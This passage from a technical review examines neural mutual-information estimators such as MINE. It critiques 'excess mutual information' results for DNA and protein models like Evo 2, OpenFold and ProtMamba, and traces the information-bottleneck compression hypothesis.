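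The protocol also did fairly well on images. For pairs of distorted MNIST digits that shared only their class, it gave 2.17 ± 0.08 nats from 16,384 pairs, against a true value of 2.30. For similar pairs from CIFAR-100, a critic built on a frozen, pretrained image network levelled off near 2.8 nats, below the 4.61 that perfectly distinct classes would give. Abdelaleem and colleagues treat this plateau as an upper limit on what the images share. But the frozen network may discard shared information, so the plateau may limit only what its features share.

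MINE looks much better in the tests by Chen and colleagues. They used synthetic images of rectangles and blurred spots (Gaussian plates), and film reviews embedded by BERT and by a model they call Llama-3 13B. The paper does not state units, but its formulas imply nats.

| Data | True value | MINE | InfoNCE | Vector copula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian plates | 1 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Gaussian plates | 3 | 2.86 | 2.63 | 2.93 |
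| Gaussian plates | 7 | 5.46 | 3.83 | 6.53 |
| Rectangles | 1 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Rectangles | 3 | 2.57 | 2.49 | 2.27 |
| Rectangles | 7 | 5.39 | 3.86 | 5.02 |
| Llama-3 13B embeddings | 2.1 | 1.83 | 1.64 | 2.01 |
| Llama-3 13B embeddings | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| BERT embeddings | 1.5 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.22 |
| BERT embeddings | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

MINE beats the copula method in three of the ten rows and InfoNCE in nine. Chen and colleagues suggest that a neural critic can represent the complicated dependence between rectangle images better than a mixture of Gaussian copulas. However, an autoencoder first compressed every image to 16 numbers and every embedding to 16 or 32 (the main text and appendix differ), so none of the estimators worked directly on high-dimensional data. The autoencoder reproduced its inputs almost perfectly, but the small details it lost can still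 carry information, so compression may explain some of the shortfall in each row.

The true values for the text are also doubtful. Chen and colleagues paired reviews so that their positive or negative labels followed a chosen joint distribution, and took the mutual information between the labels as the true value. A label with two possible values has an entropy of at most 0.69 nats, so one label per side cannot give the reported true values of 0.9, 1.5 and 2.1 nats. Joining three reviews with matching labels would give 2.08, but the paper describes no such step. Until someone explains the 2.1, the copula method's higher estimate on the Llama embeddings (2.01, compared with 1.83 for MINE) is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

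MINE does worst in the benchmark by Gritsai and colleagues, where samples are small and the true mutual information is often high. This table gives the mean squared error for samples of 300 to 500 pairs.

| Estimator | Families in MIST's training set | New families |
|---|---|---|
| MINE | 120,000 | 33,000 |
| InfoNCE | 32 | 50 |
| Latent mutual information | 30 | 46 |
| Nearest neighbour | 27 | 43 |
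| Vector copula | 16 | 24 |
| MIST | 0.28 | 8.8 |

A few very large errors could account for MINE's mean squared error in the table. One estimate that is wrong by 5,000 nats among 200 good ones would raise it to about 125,000. MINE can fail this badly because memorisation can raise its estimate without limit, while InfoNCE's estimate has a ceiling. The table therefore shows that MINE is unsafe to use on a few hundred pairs, but not how large its typical error is. MIST is much more accurate, though its error on new distribution families still corresponds to about 3 nats, and those families came from the same software library as its training data.

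In many studies, only the order of two estimates matters. In *Why DiT Models Underperform as Representation Learners without Long Skip Connections*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two diffusion transformers, a type of image generator, that differed only in whether they had connections carrying early activations directly to later layers. The network with these connections had features that were better at matching corresponding points between images, scoring 41.1 against 34.7. Meng's team argues that the connections let input noise bypass the middle layers, leaving cleaner features there.

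To test this claim, an analyst could use MINE to compare how much information the middle layers of each network hold about the noise. Repeating the estimate with two critic settings and three random seeds would show whether the networks' ranking depends on how the critic was trained. But all six runs could share the same bias, and they would cover only one trained network of each kind. Training several networks of each kind would show whether the difference comes from the connections or from chance.

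### Checklist for a published estimate

- **Units and data.** Check whether the value is in nats or bits, and whether it comes from training pairs or held-out pairs.
- **Ceilings.** Compare the estimate with the log of the batch size and with known limits, such as the entropy of the label. An InfoNCE estimate close to its ceiling may hide a much larger true value.
- **Sample size.** If the estimate exceeds ln N, look for the assumption about the data that justifies it.
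- **Shuffled pairs.** Look for a control in which the authors shuffled the pairs and retrained the critic. A training estimate well above zero in this control is a sign of memorisation.
- **Stability.** Check whether the estimate changes with fewer samples or a larger critic. Varying only the sample size can miss a critic that is too small.
- **Agreement.** Give more weight to a result that two estimators with different weaknesses both support.
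- **Error bars.** Find out what the authors repeated: batches, critics, samples or the networks themselves. Error bars from batches alone can be narrow even when the estimate is badly wrong.

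## What is excess mutual information, and does subtracting a baseline remove the bias?

Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Alignment Tax*, used MINE to estimate the mutual information between measurements of 400 proteins and columns of random numbers. The numbers had no connection with the proteins, so the true value was zero, but the estimate was 2.664 nats. The same test on 200 stretches of human DNA gave 1.681 nats.

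Raju was studying biological foundation models, which are large networks trained on protein or DNA sequences. The aim was to measure how much their representations, also called embeddings, contain about known properties of each sequence. If noise scores 2.664 nats, a raw estimate of 3 nats could be almost entirely error. Raju therefore subtracts the noise score and reports the remainder as excess mutual information:

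excess = Î(F;T) − Î(F;Z).

Here Î is MINE's estimate, F is the set of reference features, T is the embedding reduced to 50 numbers, and Z is 50 independent draws from a standard Gaussian. Raju calls the second term a matched random baseline. Subtracting it removes the bias only if MINE's estimate is biased by the same amount for the embedding as for the noise.

### The protocol

For proteins, F has 25 entries: the frequencies of the 20 amino acids, the sequence length, the net electric charge, the average tendency to repel water, and two entries that encode the species. Charge and water repulsion are weighted sums of the amino acid frequencies, so fewer than 25 of the entries are independent. Half of the proteins came from humans and half from the bacterium *E. coli*. Raju kept the first 50 amino acids of each and padded them with random ones to a length of 100, 200 or 400. For DNA, F has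 17 entries: the proportion of letters that are G or C, and the frequencies of the 16 possible pairs of neighbouring letters.

The estimate then takes six steps:

1. Run each sequence through the model and average the activations over positions (for proteins, only the first 50). This gives 768 to 4,096 numbers per sequence, depending on the model.
2. Reduce these to 50 by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of activations that vary most across sequences.
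3. Rescale every component and every feature to mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Train a critic with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units for 500 passes through the data, in batches of 64. At each step, dropout switches off a random 10% of the hidden units.
5. Average the estimate over the last 50 passes, and repeat the whole estimate with five random seeds.
6. Do the same with Gaussian noise in place of the embedding, and subtract.

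Raju describes no held-out pairs, so the estimates appear to be computed on the training pairs. The protein critic has about 52,000 parameters and is trained on each of the 400 pairs 500 times, so it could easily memorise them. This is the most likely reason the estimate for noise is so high.

The protein baseline is higher than the DNA baseline, even though 400 pairs should be harder to memorise than 200. One possible reason is that the critic gets about twice as many updates when it makes 500 passes through twice as many pairs. The protein features may also vary in more independent ways, which would make individual sequences easier to tell apart. If these explanations are right, the baseline depends on the features and the length of training as well as on the embedding's dimension. Raju reports only one DNA baseline, although the DNA features come in two versions, one computed over all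 8,192 letters of a region and the other over windows of 128.

Raju checked the estimator on pairs of single Gaussian variables with correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, whose true mutual information is 0, 0.05, 0.22 and 0.83 nats. All four estimates fell within the tolerance, which was 0.15 nats for the first three and 0.25 for the last, but an estimator that always returned zero would also have passed the first two. The check used 2,000 pairs and a smaller critic, whereas the protein estimates used 400 pairs with 75 numbers in each. It shows that the code works on an easy problem with little bias to remove. To test the subtraction, a researcher could plant a known amount of information in 50-dimensional vectors, use 400 pairs and the critic from the protein estimates, and see whether the excess matches the known amount.

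Raju also repeated the analysis with 30 and 100 components and found broadly the same ordering of models. This result makes the choice of 50 less worrying, but it does not test whether embeddings and noise have equal biases.

### The equal-bias assumption

Write b(T) for the bias of the embedding's estimate and b(Z) for that of the noise's. Noise shares no information with the features, so its whole score is bias, and on average

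excess = I(F;T) + b(T) − b(Z).

If the two biases are equal, the excess is correct on average. Raju justifies this assumption by saying that MINE's bias grows with dimension and is "independent of the true MI", and cites *MINE* as support. But in that paper, Belghazi and colleagues correct a different bias, in the minibatch gradient.

The following hypothetical cases show what happens if the biases differ. All values are in nats, and the noise baseline is 2.66.

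| Representation | True information | Bias | Estimate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.66 | 3.66 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.16 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.84 |
| D | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.34 |

Only A's excess is correct. B holds as much information as A, but its estimate is lower than the one for noise. C holds six times as much information as D but has a lower excess. Subtracting the baseline can't correct this ranking, because it lowers every estimate by the same 2.66 nats. When researchers compare two models on the same features, the baseline cancels, so the difference in excess equals the difference between the raw estimates.

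Raju reports excess values of about −1.3 nats for a protein model called ProtMamba, and interprets a negative excess as a sign that embeddings "carry less structure" than random noise. But noise holds no information and mutual information is never negative, so an embedding cannot hold less information than noise. A negative excess means that the embedding's bias is lower than the noise's by more than the information the embedding holds. Equal biases would give an excess of zero or more, so if run-to-run variation is too small to explain the negative value, the equal-bias assumption must be false for that embedding.

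A negative excess also doesn't show that the embedding contains no information. B has an excess of −0.16 even though it contains 1 nat of information, and an embedding with no information and a bias of 2.5 would have the same excess.

At the other extreme, suppose a representation gives every protein the same 50 numbers. Shuffling changes nothing, so the true and shuffled pairs are identical. The critic has nothing to memorise, and its estimate cannot exceed zero. The excess would be at most −2.66 nats, compared with zero for noise, although neither contains any information.

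### Why the biases can differ

**Scale** is the easiest difference to remove. If one embedding has much larger values than another, small differences between sequences can change the critic's output more, so it may memorise them faster. Raju's rescaling prevents this. Because principal components are uncorrelated, the rescaled embedding also has the same means, variances and correlations as the noise, apart from sampling error. However, rescaling makes the weakest of the 50 components as large as the strongest, which makes memorising easier if the weak components mostly reflect quirks of individual sequences.

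**Effective dimension** can still differ. For example, if an angle θ is uniform around the circle, the 50 numbers cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, ..., cos 25θ, sin 25θ are uncorrelated and have equal variances. After rescaling, their means, variances and correlations match those of 50-dimensional noise, but all 50 depend on one variable. With 400 evenly spaced angles, neighbouring points lie about 1.6 units apart, while two typical noise vectors are about 10 units apart. The critic's scores must therefore change much more steeply to distinguish neighbours on the curve than for noise, so memorisation is likely to be slower and the bias lower.

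Clustering has a similar effect. Suppose the embeddings hold no information about the features but occupy only a few distinct positions, each shared by the same number of proteins. If the critic memorises everything it can, its estimate over all pairings equals the log of the number of positions, which is 2.30 nats for ten positions and 0.69 for two. With noise, all 400 proteins have different positions, so the limit is ln 400, or 5.99 nats. Real clusters have some width, so a critic could in principle separate their members, but it may not learn to do so in the time available.

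The bias also depends on the true mutual information. If the code compares all pairings of 400 proteins, no estimate can exceed 5.99 nats. When the true value is 5 nats, the upward bias is therefore at most 0.99 nats, and subtracting the 2.66-nat baseline leaves at most 3.33. Even without this ceiling, MINE's estimate can fall further below the true value as the dependence grows, as it did in the tests by McAllester and Stratos.

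Song and Ermon showed that random error can also grow with the true information. Raju's noise baselines had standard deviations of only 0.054 nats (protein) and 0.033 nats (DNA) across the five runs. For the more informative protein models, the standard deviation of the excess was as high as 0.76 nats, although Raju describes the run-to-run figure as below 0.15 in all conditions. A stable noise baseline is therefore weak evidence that the other estimates are reliable.

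For some simpler estimators, a formula based on sample size and dimension does work. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) estimates the probability that each neuron fires in response to each stimulus and calculates mutual information from these probabilities. The bias grows with the number of probabilities estimated and shrinks in proportion to the amount of data. Even so, the paper corrects the bias by extrapolating to unlimited data rather than subtracting a noise score.

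### Evidence from neuroscience

Neuroscientists use a correction similar to Raju's when they estimate how much a neuron's spikes (brief electrical pulses) reveal about a stimulus. They shuffle the recording to break its link with the stimulus, repeat the estimate and subtract the result. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* points out that this is correct with unlimited data, because the shuffled estimate falls to zero and the original estimate converges to the true value, but there is then no bias to remove.

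With limited data, the subtraction often removes too much. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* found a small downward error in simulations, which it attributes to the upward bias being larger when information is lower. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* reports a slight underestimate when the true information is high and a more accurate correction when it is low. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis* found a severe underestimate in its simulations.

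A formula in Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, helps to explain the direction of the error. When researchers count responses directly and have many trials, the bias in nats is approximately

[Σ (R_s − 1) − (R − 1)] / (2N),

where N is the number of trials, R_s is the number of different responses that stimulus s can produce, R is the number that occur across all stimuli, and the sum runs over the stimuli. Suppose there are four stimuli and 16 possible responses, and each stimulus can produce eight of them. The bias is then (4 × 7 − 15)/(2N), or 13/(2N). After shuffling, any response can accompany any stimulus, so the bias becomes (4 × 15 − 15)/(2N), or 45/(2N). The subtraction removes about three and a half times the actual bias.

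Subtracting a shuffled baseline can help one estimator and harm another. Kühn, Mahuas and Ferrari (2025), in *Diagrammatic expansion for the mutual-information rate in the realm of limited statistics*, explicitly assume that the original and shuffled data have equal biases. Their estimator models only pairwise correlations between spike counts at different times, and it needed the correction to perform well. The correction made the estimate worse for a method that counts whole patterns of spikes. They suspect that shuffling introduced spurious, more complex correlations, which affect the counting method but not theirs.

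These results show that a shuffled baseline can have a very different bias from the original data, even though shuffling preserves far more of the data's structure than Gaussian noise does. They do not establish the size or direction of the error for MINE, which memorises pairs instead of counting responses.

### Alternative baselines and checks

Researchers can also shuffle the embeddings, pairing each protein's features with another protein's embedding, and retrain the critic. The true information is then zero, as with Gaussian noise, but the embeddings keep their clusters and effective dimension. In the example where every protein has the same embedding, the shuffled baseline is zero and the excess is correctly zero. Each model needs its own baseline, but computing one takes little compute with only 400 pairs. The remaining weakness is that the bias may change with the true information.

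A researcher doesn't need to subtract a baseline just to test whether an embedding holds any information about the features. They can shuffle the embeddings 99 times and check whether the original estimate exceeds all 99 shuffled ones, which would happen only 1% of the time if the embeddings and features were independent. Ince and colleagues recommend uncorrected estimates for this test because bias corrections add variance and make a real dependence harder to detect.

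Subtracting an untrained network's score is useful for estimating what training added, but not how much information the trained model holds, because it removes real information along with bias. A protein model typically begins by looking up a vector for each amino acid. Averaging these vectors over a sequence gives a sum weighted by the amino acid frequencies. Even if the vectors are random, an analyst can generally recover the frequencies from that sum if the vectors have at least 20 dimensions. An untrained network can therefore hold much of the information in F.

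Probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations, raise a similar problem because a powerful probe can memorise its training examples. One remedy is a control task, in which each type of input, such as each word, gets a fixed random label. Researchers train the same probe on the real labels and on the random ones, then compare the two accuracies. As with excess mutual information, the difference is easy to interpret only if memorisation contributes equally to both scores, and a probe that finds a real pattern may memorise less.

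Held-out scoring avoids the need for a noise baseline. *Data-Efficient Mutual Information Neural Estimator* (2019) takes this approach. The number of held-out pairs needed does not depend on the size of the network, because the critic is fixed before scoring. With scores limited to between −1 and 1, the paper calculates that 10,742 pairs are enough for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, compared with 18.8 million for MINE. This error is measured against the critic's own bound, which may be far below the true mutual information. The 10,742 figure is a worst case, so a smaller sample can still be useful. However, setting aside some of Raju's 400 proteins would leave even fewer for training.

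A held-out estimate well above its sampling error is better evidence of real information than positive excess mutual information, because noise should give an estimate of about zero or less on held-out pairs.

Abdelaleem and colleagues' protocol extrapolates from smaller samples and doesn't assume that noise and embeddings have equal biases. But it needs enough data to divide, and splitting 400 proteins into ten parts would leave only 40 in each.

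### Other meanings of "excess" information

"Excess mutual information" is not a standard term, and similar phrases refer to different quantities. One is I(X;T) − I(T;Y), the information a representation holds about the input that is irrelevant to the label. *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (2020) calls this superfluous information and writes

I(X;T) = I(X;T|Y) + I(T;Y),

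where I(X;T|Y) is what the representation still reveals about the input once the label is known. In Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task, for example, a layer that keeps every input pattern distinct holds 7.6 superfluous nats. This is a difference between two true quantities, not a correction for estimation error. From the perspective of the information bottleneck, a low value is desirable, whereas Raju treats a high excess as a sign of a more informative model.

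In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020), Tian, Sun and colleagues use "excess info" to mean the information that two views in the training data share beyond what the eventual task requires. The views show the same thing, such as two altered copies of one image, and the network is trained to match them. They argue that the best views share all the information relevant to the task and nothing else.

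In *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compute a score that resembles Raju's in form but has a different purpose. They use MINE's formula to estimate the mutual information between successive layers of a language model, then subtract the average estimate for single tokens (words or parts of words) from the estimate for a whole sequence. They interpret the difference as a measure of how well the model extracts meaning. The single-token estimate is not a noise baseline, because it can contain real information too. The two estimates also involve very different numbers of inputs. One of their data sets has 25 possible single tokens and 303,600 sequences, with entropies of 3.2 and 12.6 nats. A network that only kept these inputs distinct could therefore score 9.4 nats without extracting any meaning.

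## What has excess mutual information shown, and does it measure compression?

Raju applied excess mutual information to four finished models, one for DNA and three for proteins:

- Evo 2 is a DNA model with 7 billion parameters. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* describes its training data as 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. It can process up to a million letters at once.
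- ESM-1b is a protein model with 650 million parameters.
- OpenFold is an open-source version of AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure. Raju ran it in a mode that passes ESM-1b's output through 48 further blocks, together called the Evoformer.
- ProtMamba is a smaller protein model, with 107 million parameters. Sgarbossa, Malbranke and Bitbol (2025), in *ProtMamba*, trained it on related proteins joined end to end.

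The table gives the results in nats. The raw estimates add back the noise baselines of 1.68 nats for DNA and 2.66 for proteins. The last column is the log of the number of sequences.

| Representation | Excess | Raw estimate | ln N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, whole region of 8,192 letters | 2.81 | 4.49 | 5.30 |
| Evo 2, three windows of 128 letters | 2.35 to 2.55 | 4.03 to 4.23 | 5.30 |
| ESM-1b, length 100 / 200 / 400 | 8.33 / 8.58 / 9.29 | 10.99 / 11.24 / 11.95 | 5.99 |
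| OpenFold, length 100 / 200 / 400 | 10.78 / 11.03 / 11.60 | 13.44 / 13.69 / 14.26 | 5.99 |
| ProtMamba, length 100 / 200 / 400 | −1.33 / −1.21 / −1.25 | 1.33 / 1.45 / 1.41 | 5.99 |

Raju interprets these results as three kinds of failure. In "local-global decoupling", Evo 2 captures short-range composition but does not combine it into long-range structure. In "representational compression", OpenFold concentrates useful information but distorts the geometry of its representation in the process. In "geometric vacuity", ProtMamba's embeddings are stable under small sequence changes only because they contain nothing.

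### Does Evo 2 miss long-range structure?

Evo 2's excess for the whole region is 14% above the average for the three windows, although the region is 64 times as long. Raju concludes that the extra context adds almost nothing. The percentage depends on the baseline, and falls to 8.5% for the raw estimates. A bigger problem is that the reference features are only the proportion of G and C and the frequencies of neighbouring pairs of letters. A model that only counted pairs could reach the maximum score, and also representing every gene in the region would not raise it.

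The comparison may not vary the context. Raju averages Evo 2's activations over either 128 positions or all 8,192. Evo 2 processes DNA from left to right, so if the windows come from a run over the whole region, as the description suggests, the activations at position 4,000 can reflect all the letters before it.

Raju's appendix also states in advance that local scores substantially above the global one would confirm decoupling. All three local scores were lower, and Raju treats this as confirmation too.

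A second check used a probe to tell human DNA from yeast DNA. Its accuracy was 0.850 when Evo 2 had a context of 8,192 letters and 0.855 with about a million. But the informative stretch was always 1,000 letters long and Raju filled the rest with random letters, so even a model that used long context perfectly would have gained nothing.

Raju's strongest evidence comes from a test that does not use MINE. Raju measured the distances between the embeddings of different DNA sequences, replaced every sequence with its reverse complement (the sequence of the opposite strand), and checked how well the distances kept their order. A score of 1 would mean that the order did not change.

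| Sequences | Score |
|---|---|
| Real human DNA | 0.873 |
| Real DNA, shuffled but with each sequence's pair counts intact | 0.858 |
| Synthetic DNA with the same average pair frequencies | 0.167 |
| Random letters | 0.139 |

Shuffling destroys genes and every other long-range pattern but barely changes the score. Raju concludes that Evo 2's embeddings work as histograms of short subsequences. The experiment shows that each sequence's composition largely determines the distances between averaged embeddings, but these embeddings could also contain other information in directions that contribute little to those distances.

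Other studies suggest that Evo 2's representations contain more than letter counts. The developers' paper reports internal features that match the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes and the binding sites of regulatory proteins. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* found that distances between the average embeddings of more than 2,400 bacterial species track how closely the species are related. However, Goodfire could also predict the relevant part of the embeddings from the frequencies of combinations of up to four letters, with a correlation of about 0.9, so this result may reflect counting.

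The best evidence on long-range structure comes from Lee (2026), *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model*. Inside a cell, DNA folds into loops, many anchored at pairs of sites that bind a protein called CTCF. Lee tested Evo 2 on windows of a million letters. Its likelihoods did not distinguish changes that should disrupt the folding from matched random changes, and it did not reliably generate correctly oriented pairs of sites. Lee concludes that Evo 2 has learned the local pattern of CTCF sites but not the higher-order organisation. Raju may therefore be right about Evo 2, but the 14% figure is not good evidence of that.

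### Are OpenFold's scores possible?

The raw estimates for OpenFold are more than twice the log of the sample size. The ln N limit implies that 400 pairs are too few to justify such a value without further assumptions about the data, and Raju offers none.

The source of the proteins also limits the mutual information. Raju drew them from Swiss-Prot, a curated database with fewer than 30,000 entries for humans and this strain of *E. coli* combined. A protein drawn from that pool has an entropy of at most ln 30,000, or 10.3 nats. The reference features are functions of the protein, so no embedding can share more than 10.3 nats with them. OpenFold's scores exceed this limit at all three lengths, even after Raju subtracts the baseline. A wider population of proteins would have a higher limit, but 400 proteins from this pool provide little evidence about that population.

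The effect of padding is also suspicious. The random amino acids added after the first 50 carry no information about the features, yet ESM-1b's excess rises by almost 1 nat as the length goes from 100 to 400, more than twice the standard deviation between runs. Random padding may make each protein's embedding more distinctive and so easier for the critic to memorise.

Raju trained probes to tell human proteins from *E. coli* ones and describes the results as agreeing with MINE. For OpenFold, the two moved in opposite directions:

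| Length | Excess (nats) | Accuracy of linear probe | Accuracy of best non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.78 | 0.843 | 0.863 |
| 200 | 11.03 | 0.820 | 0.835 |
| 400 | 11.60 | 0.780 | 0.833 |

A probe accuracy of 0.843, where guessing would give 0.5, shows that OpenFold's embeddings contain information about the species. But species is a binary feature, so it can account for at most 0.69 nats, and this accuracy guarantees only about 0.26. The probe results therefore don't establish whether the other 10 nats are real.

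### How can a later layer gain information?

OpenFold's excess mutual information is 2.3 to 2.5 nats higher than ESM-1b's at every length. Raju attributes the difference to "structural context" added by the Evoformer. The features cannot show this, because they record which amino acids a protein contains, not how it folds. *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold* (2026) studied the corresponding part of a similar model and found that it first processes the chemistry of how amino acids interact, then the geometry of the fold. The Evoformer could do the same without sharing any more information with amino acid frequencies.

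The data processing inequality seems to rule out any gain, because if the Evoformer receives the protein only through ESM-1b's output, it cannot hold more information about the features than that output does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies the same theorem to language models and concludes that a sentence's embeddings contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself, if the encoding is invertible. Likewise, if ESM-1b gives every sequence a different output, that output already contains all the information about composition, so the Evoformer cannot add any.

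The theorem applies to the complete activations, however, and Raju measured an average over 50 positions, reduced to 50 components. Averaging can hide information that a later layer makes visible again. Suppose a unit has the values +1 and −1 at two positions for one protein, and −1 and +1 for another. Both proteins have an average of zero, so the average doesn't distinguish them. If the next layer copies the value at the first position to both positions, the averages become +1 and −1. The information in the average has increased, although the network has created none. The Evoformer combines information across positions, so it could have this effect.

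The reduction to 50 components could also favour the Evoformer, because its output has 384 numbers per position and ESM-1b's has 1,280. Raju found that the gap persisted with 30 and 100 components. This makes the explanation less likely but does not exclude it, since even 100 components leave out most of ESM-1b's dimensions.

Another possible explanation is that the Evoformer receives the sequence directly. AlphaFold2 supplies the amino acid identities to its trunk separately, and if OpenFold does the same in this mode, the Evoformer could recover details that ESM-1b had lost. OpenFold's instructions for the mode, *Soloseq inference*, state that without templates (known structures of similar proteins) the model uses only the ESM-1b embeddings. That wording contrasts embeddings with templates, so it leaves open whether the model also receives the identities.

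Finally, the features may have become easier to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines a measure of information for an observer with limited computing power. An encrypted message has high mutual information with its contents, but such an observer cannot use that information until the message is decrypted. Under this definition, processing can increase information. MINE's small critic is also a limited observer, so a higher estimate may mean only that the Evoformer makes composition easier to extract, in which case it is wrong to describe the mutual information as "amplified".

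Both layers' raw estimates are implausibly high, so a difference in bias between them is at least as good an explanation as any of these. A simple test would be to predict each amino acid's frequency in held-out proteins from the full pooled output of each layer. If the Evoformer's output predicted the frequencies no better than the other layer's, the 2.3 to 2.5 nats would probably be an artefact of the projection or of MINE.

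The evidence for distorted geometry comes from Procrustes analysis, which rotates and rescales one set of points to fit another and measures the remaining mismatch. The mismatch between ESM-1b's embeddings and the Evoformer's was 0.164, 0.162 and 0.149 at the three lengths, where zero would mean identical shapes. The Evoformer therefore rearranges the embeddings. But ESM-1b's arrangement is not the true geometry of proteins, so this change could be a distortion or an improvement.

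### Is ProtMamba empty?

ProtMamba's negative excess cannot mean that its embeddings contain less information than noise, as the previous section explained. The probes are better evidence because they need no baseline. They could not extract the species from ProtMamba's averaged embeddings: a linear probe and two non-linear ones all had accuracies between 0.49 and 0.51 at every length. OpenFold's embeddings of the same kind of data gave accuracies over 0.84, so the first 50 amino acids do contain information about the species.

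This is weaker evidence that they contain nothing at all, because the probes tested only one of the 25 features. Testing three lengths also adds less evidence than it seems to. ProtMamba processes a sequence from left to right, so padding after the first 50 amino acids cannot affect their activations, and the three tests are nearly the same test.

Raju reports a perplexity of 40.1, which suggests that the model was not working properly in this experiment. Raju calls the value reasonable and infers that the model still predicts amino acids well. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A model that gave all 20 amino acids equal probability would score 20. Sgarbossa and colleagues report a perplexity as low as 7.70 when the model also receives related proteins. Random padding may explain part of the difference, but a perplexity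 of 40.1 does not show that the model predicts amino acids well.

Numerical precision is another possible cause. Raju extracted the embeddings in 16-bit arithmetic, but computed the perplexity in 32-bit because the output layer overflowed and returned invalid values. Extracting the embeddings again in 32-bit would show whether precision affected them too.

The output layer computes its predictions from the final activations, so by the data processing inequality those activations must contain any information that the predictions do. Averaging the activations over 50 positions may remove some of it, which could explain Raju's suggestion that the output layer uses information the embeddings do not expose. ProtMamba can represent useful properties of proteins when it has the context it was trained to use. With 200 related sequences as context, its predictions of the effects of mutations had an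 average rank correlation of 0.406 with laboratory measurements across 217 data sets. ESM-2, a protein model with six times as many parameters, reached 0.414. "Vacuity" therefore applies, at most, to averaged embeddings of isolated protein fragments.

### Does excess mutual information measure compression?

Excess mutual information does not measure information compression, which is a fall in I(X;T) during training. Raju uses "representational compression" to mean that a finished model has high estimated information about chosen features and a changed geometry. The two are easy to confuse because Raju writes the estimated quantity as I(X;X̂), where X is the reference features rather than the whole input.

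The term is also odd within Raju's own framework, rate-distortion theory, which gives the smallest amount of information needed to reproduce a source within a permitted error. Keeping less information means more compression, so by this standard the model with the highest mutual information is the least compressed. The theory also allows error to fall as information rises, so it does not predict that OpenFold's high mutual information must come with distorted geometry.

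When F is a function of X, the earlier formula for superfluous information also holds with F in place of the label:

I(X;T) = I(F;T) + I(X;T|F).

The last term, the information about the input beyond the features, can be much larger than the other term. Suppose a protein fragment consists of 50 independent amino acids, each equally likely to be any of the 20. Its entropy is 50 × ln 20, or 149.8 nats, of which the amino acid counts account for 33.4 and the order of the amino acids for 116.4. If training made a layer discard the order completely but keep the counts, I(X;T) would fall by more than three quarters but I(F;T) would not change, so excess mutual information would not reflect the compression. The estimate could also rise during such training if the counts became easier for the critic to extract.

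Testing for compression would require estimating I(X;T) for the same layer and inputs at many points during training. Raju compares models, layers and sequence lengths, but not stages of training. Copies of the model saved during training would make this comparison possible. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* describes how OpenFold's developers examined such stages and found that independent training runs followed a similar progression, starting with a one-dimensional representation of the structure.

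Refitting the reduction to 50 components at each stage could change the estimate even if the layer's total information stayed the same, so the measurement should use one fixed reduction or none. The researchers would also have to state how much noise or rounding the activations contain, since that determines whether two similar inputs count as distinct. They would need more than 400 proteins, because a layer that separates all 400 already reaches the sample's maximum of 5.99 nats, and the estimate would stay there even if the layer lost the ability to separate other, more similar proteins.

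Detecting geometric compression requires separate measurements at the same stages, such as the spread of embeddings within each class relative to the distance between classes. Procrustes mismatch cannot replace them because it does not change when the whole representation shrinks uniformly, and it has the same value whether clusters tighten or spread out by a given amount between stages.

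## Why did researchers think that training compresses representations?

The idea began as a theoretical argument by Tishby and Zaslavsky, who in 2015 applied the information bottleneck's trade-off between I(X;T) and I(T;Y) to deep networks. They argued on statistical grounds that keeping less information about the input should help. A network learns from a limited sample, in which T can appear to predict the label better than it really does. They cited a bound under which the true I(T;Y) falls short of the sample's value by at most a constant times KL/√n, where K is the number of values T takes, L is the number of values the label takes and n is the number of examples in the sample. They took K to be roughly exp(I(X;T)), so each reduction of 0.69 nats in I(X;T) halves the bound.

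Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that compression is "necessary for generalization", meaning good performance on inputs outside the training sample. The bound does not support a claim this strong, because it limits only the worst case, and a network with a large K may still generalise well. The 2015 paper contained no experiments. It sketched a hypothetical path through the information plane, and they saw no reason to believe that existing training methods would reach the best trade-off.

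### The 2017 experiment

Two years later, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that ordinary training compresses representations even though its objective doesn't include compression. Each input in their main task was a string of 12 binary digits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere. A formula gave each of the 4,096 possible strings a score that did not change when the sphere was rotated, so the strings fell into 64 groups whose members shared a score. The label depended on whether the score exceeded a threshold, with a little randomness for scores close to it. A layer could therefore keep only the group, which carries at most ln 64, or 4.16 nats, of information, without losing any information about the label.

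The network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Each unit calculated a weighted sum of its inputs, called the net input, and passed it through an activation function. This function was tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, except in the final layer, which used a shifted version. The researchers trained the network by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each step to estimate how to change the weights. They repeated the training 50 times with different starting weights and different training samples, each usually containing 85% of the strings.

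To estimate mutual information, they divided the range of each unit into 30 equal bins and treated a layer's list of bin numbers as T. They calculated I(X;T) and I(T;Y) over all 4,096 strings, so there was no sampling error. Since the input determines the bin numbers, the estimate of I(X;T) equals the entropy of those lists. The estimate falls when strings that used to have different lists come to share one.

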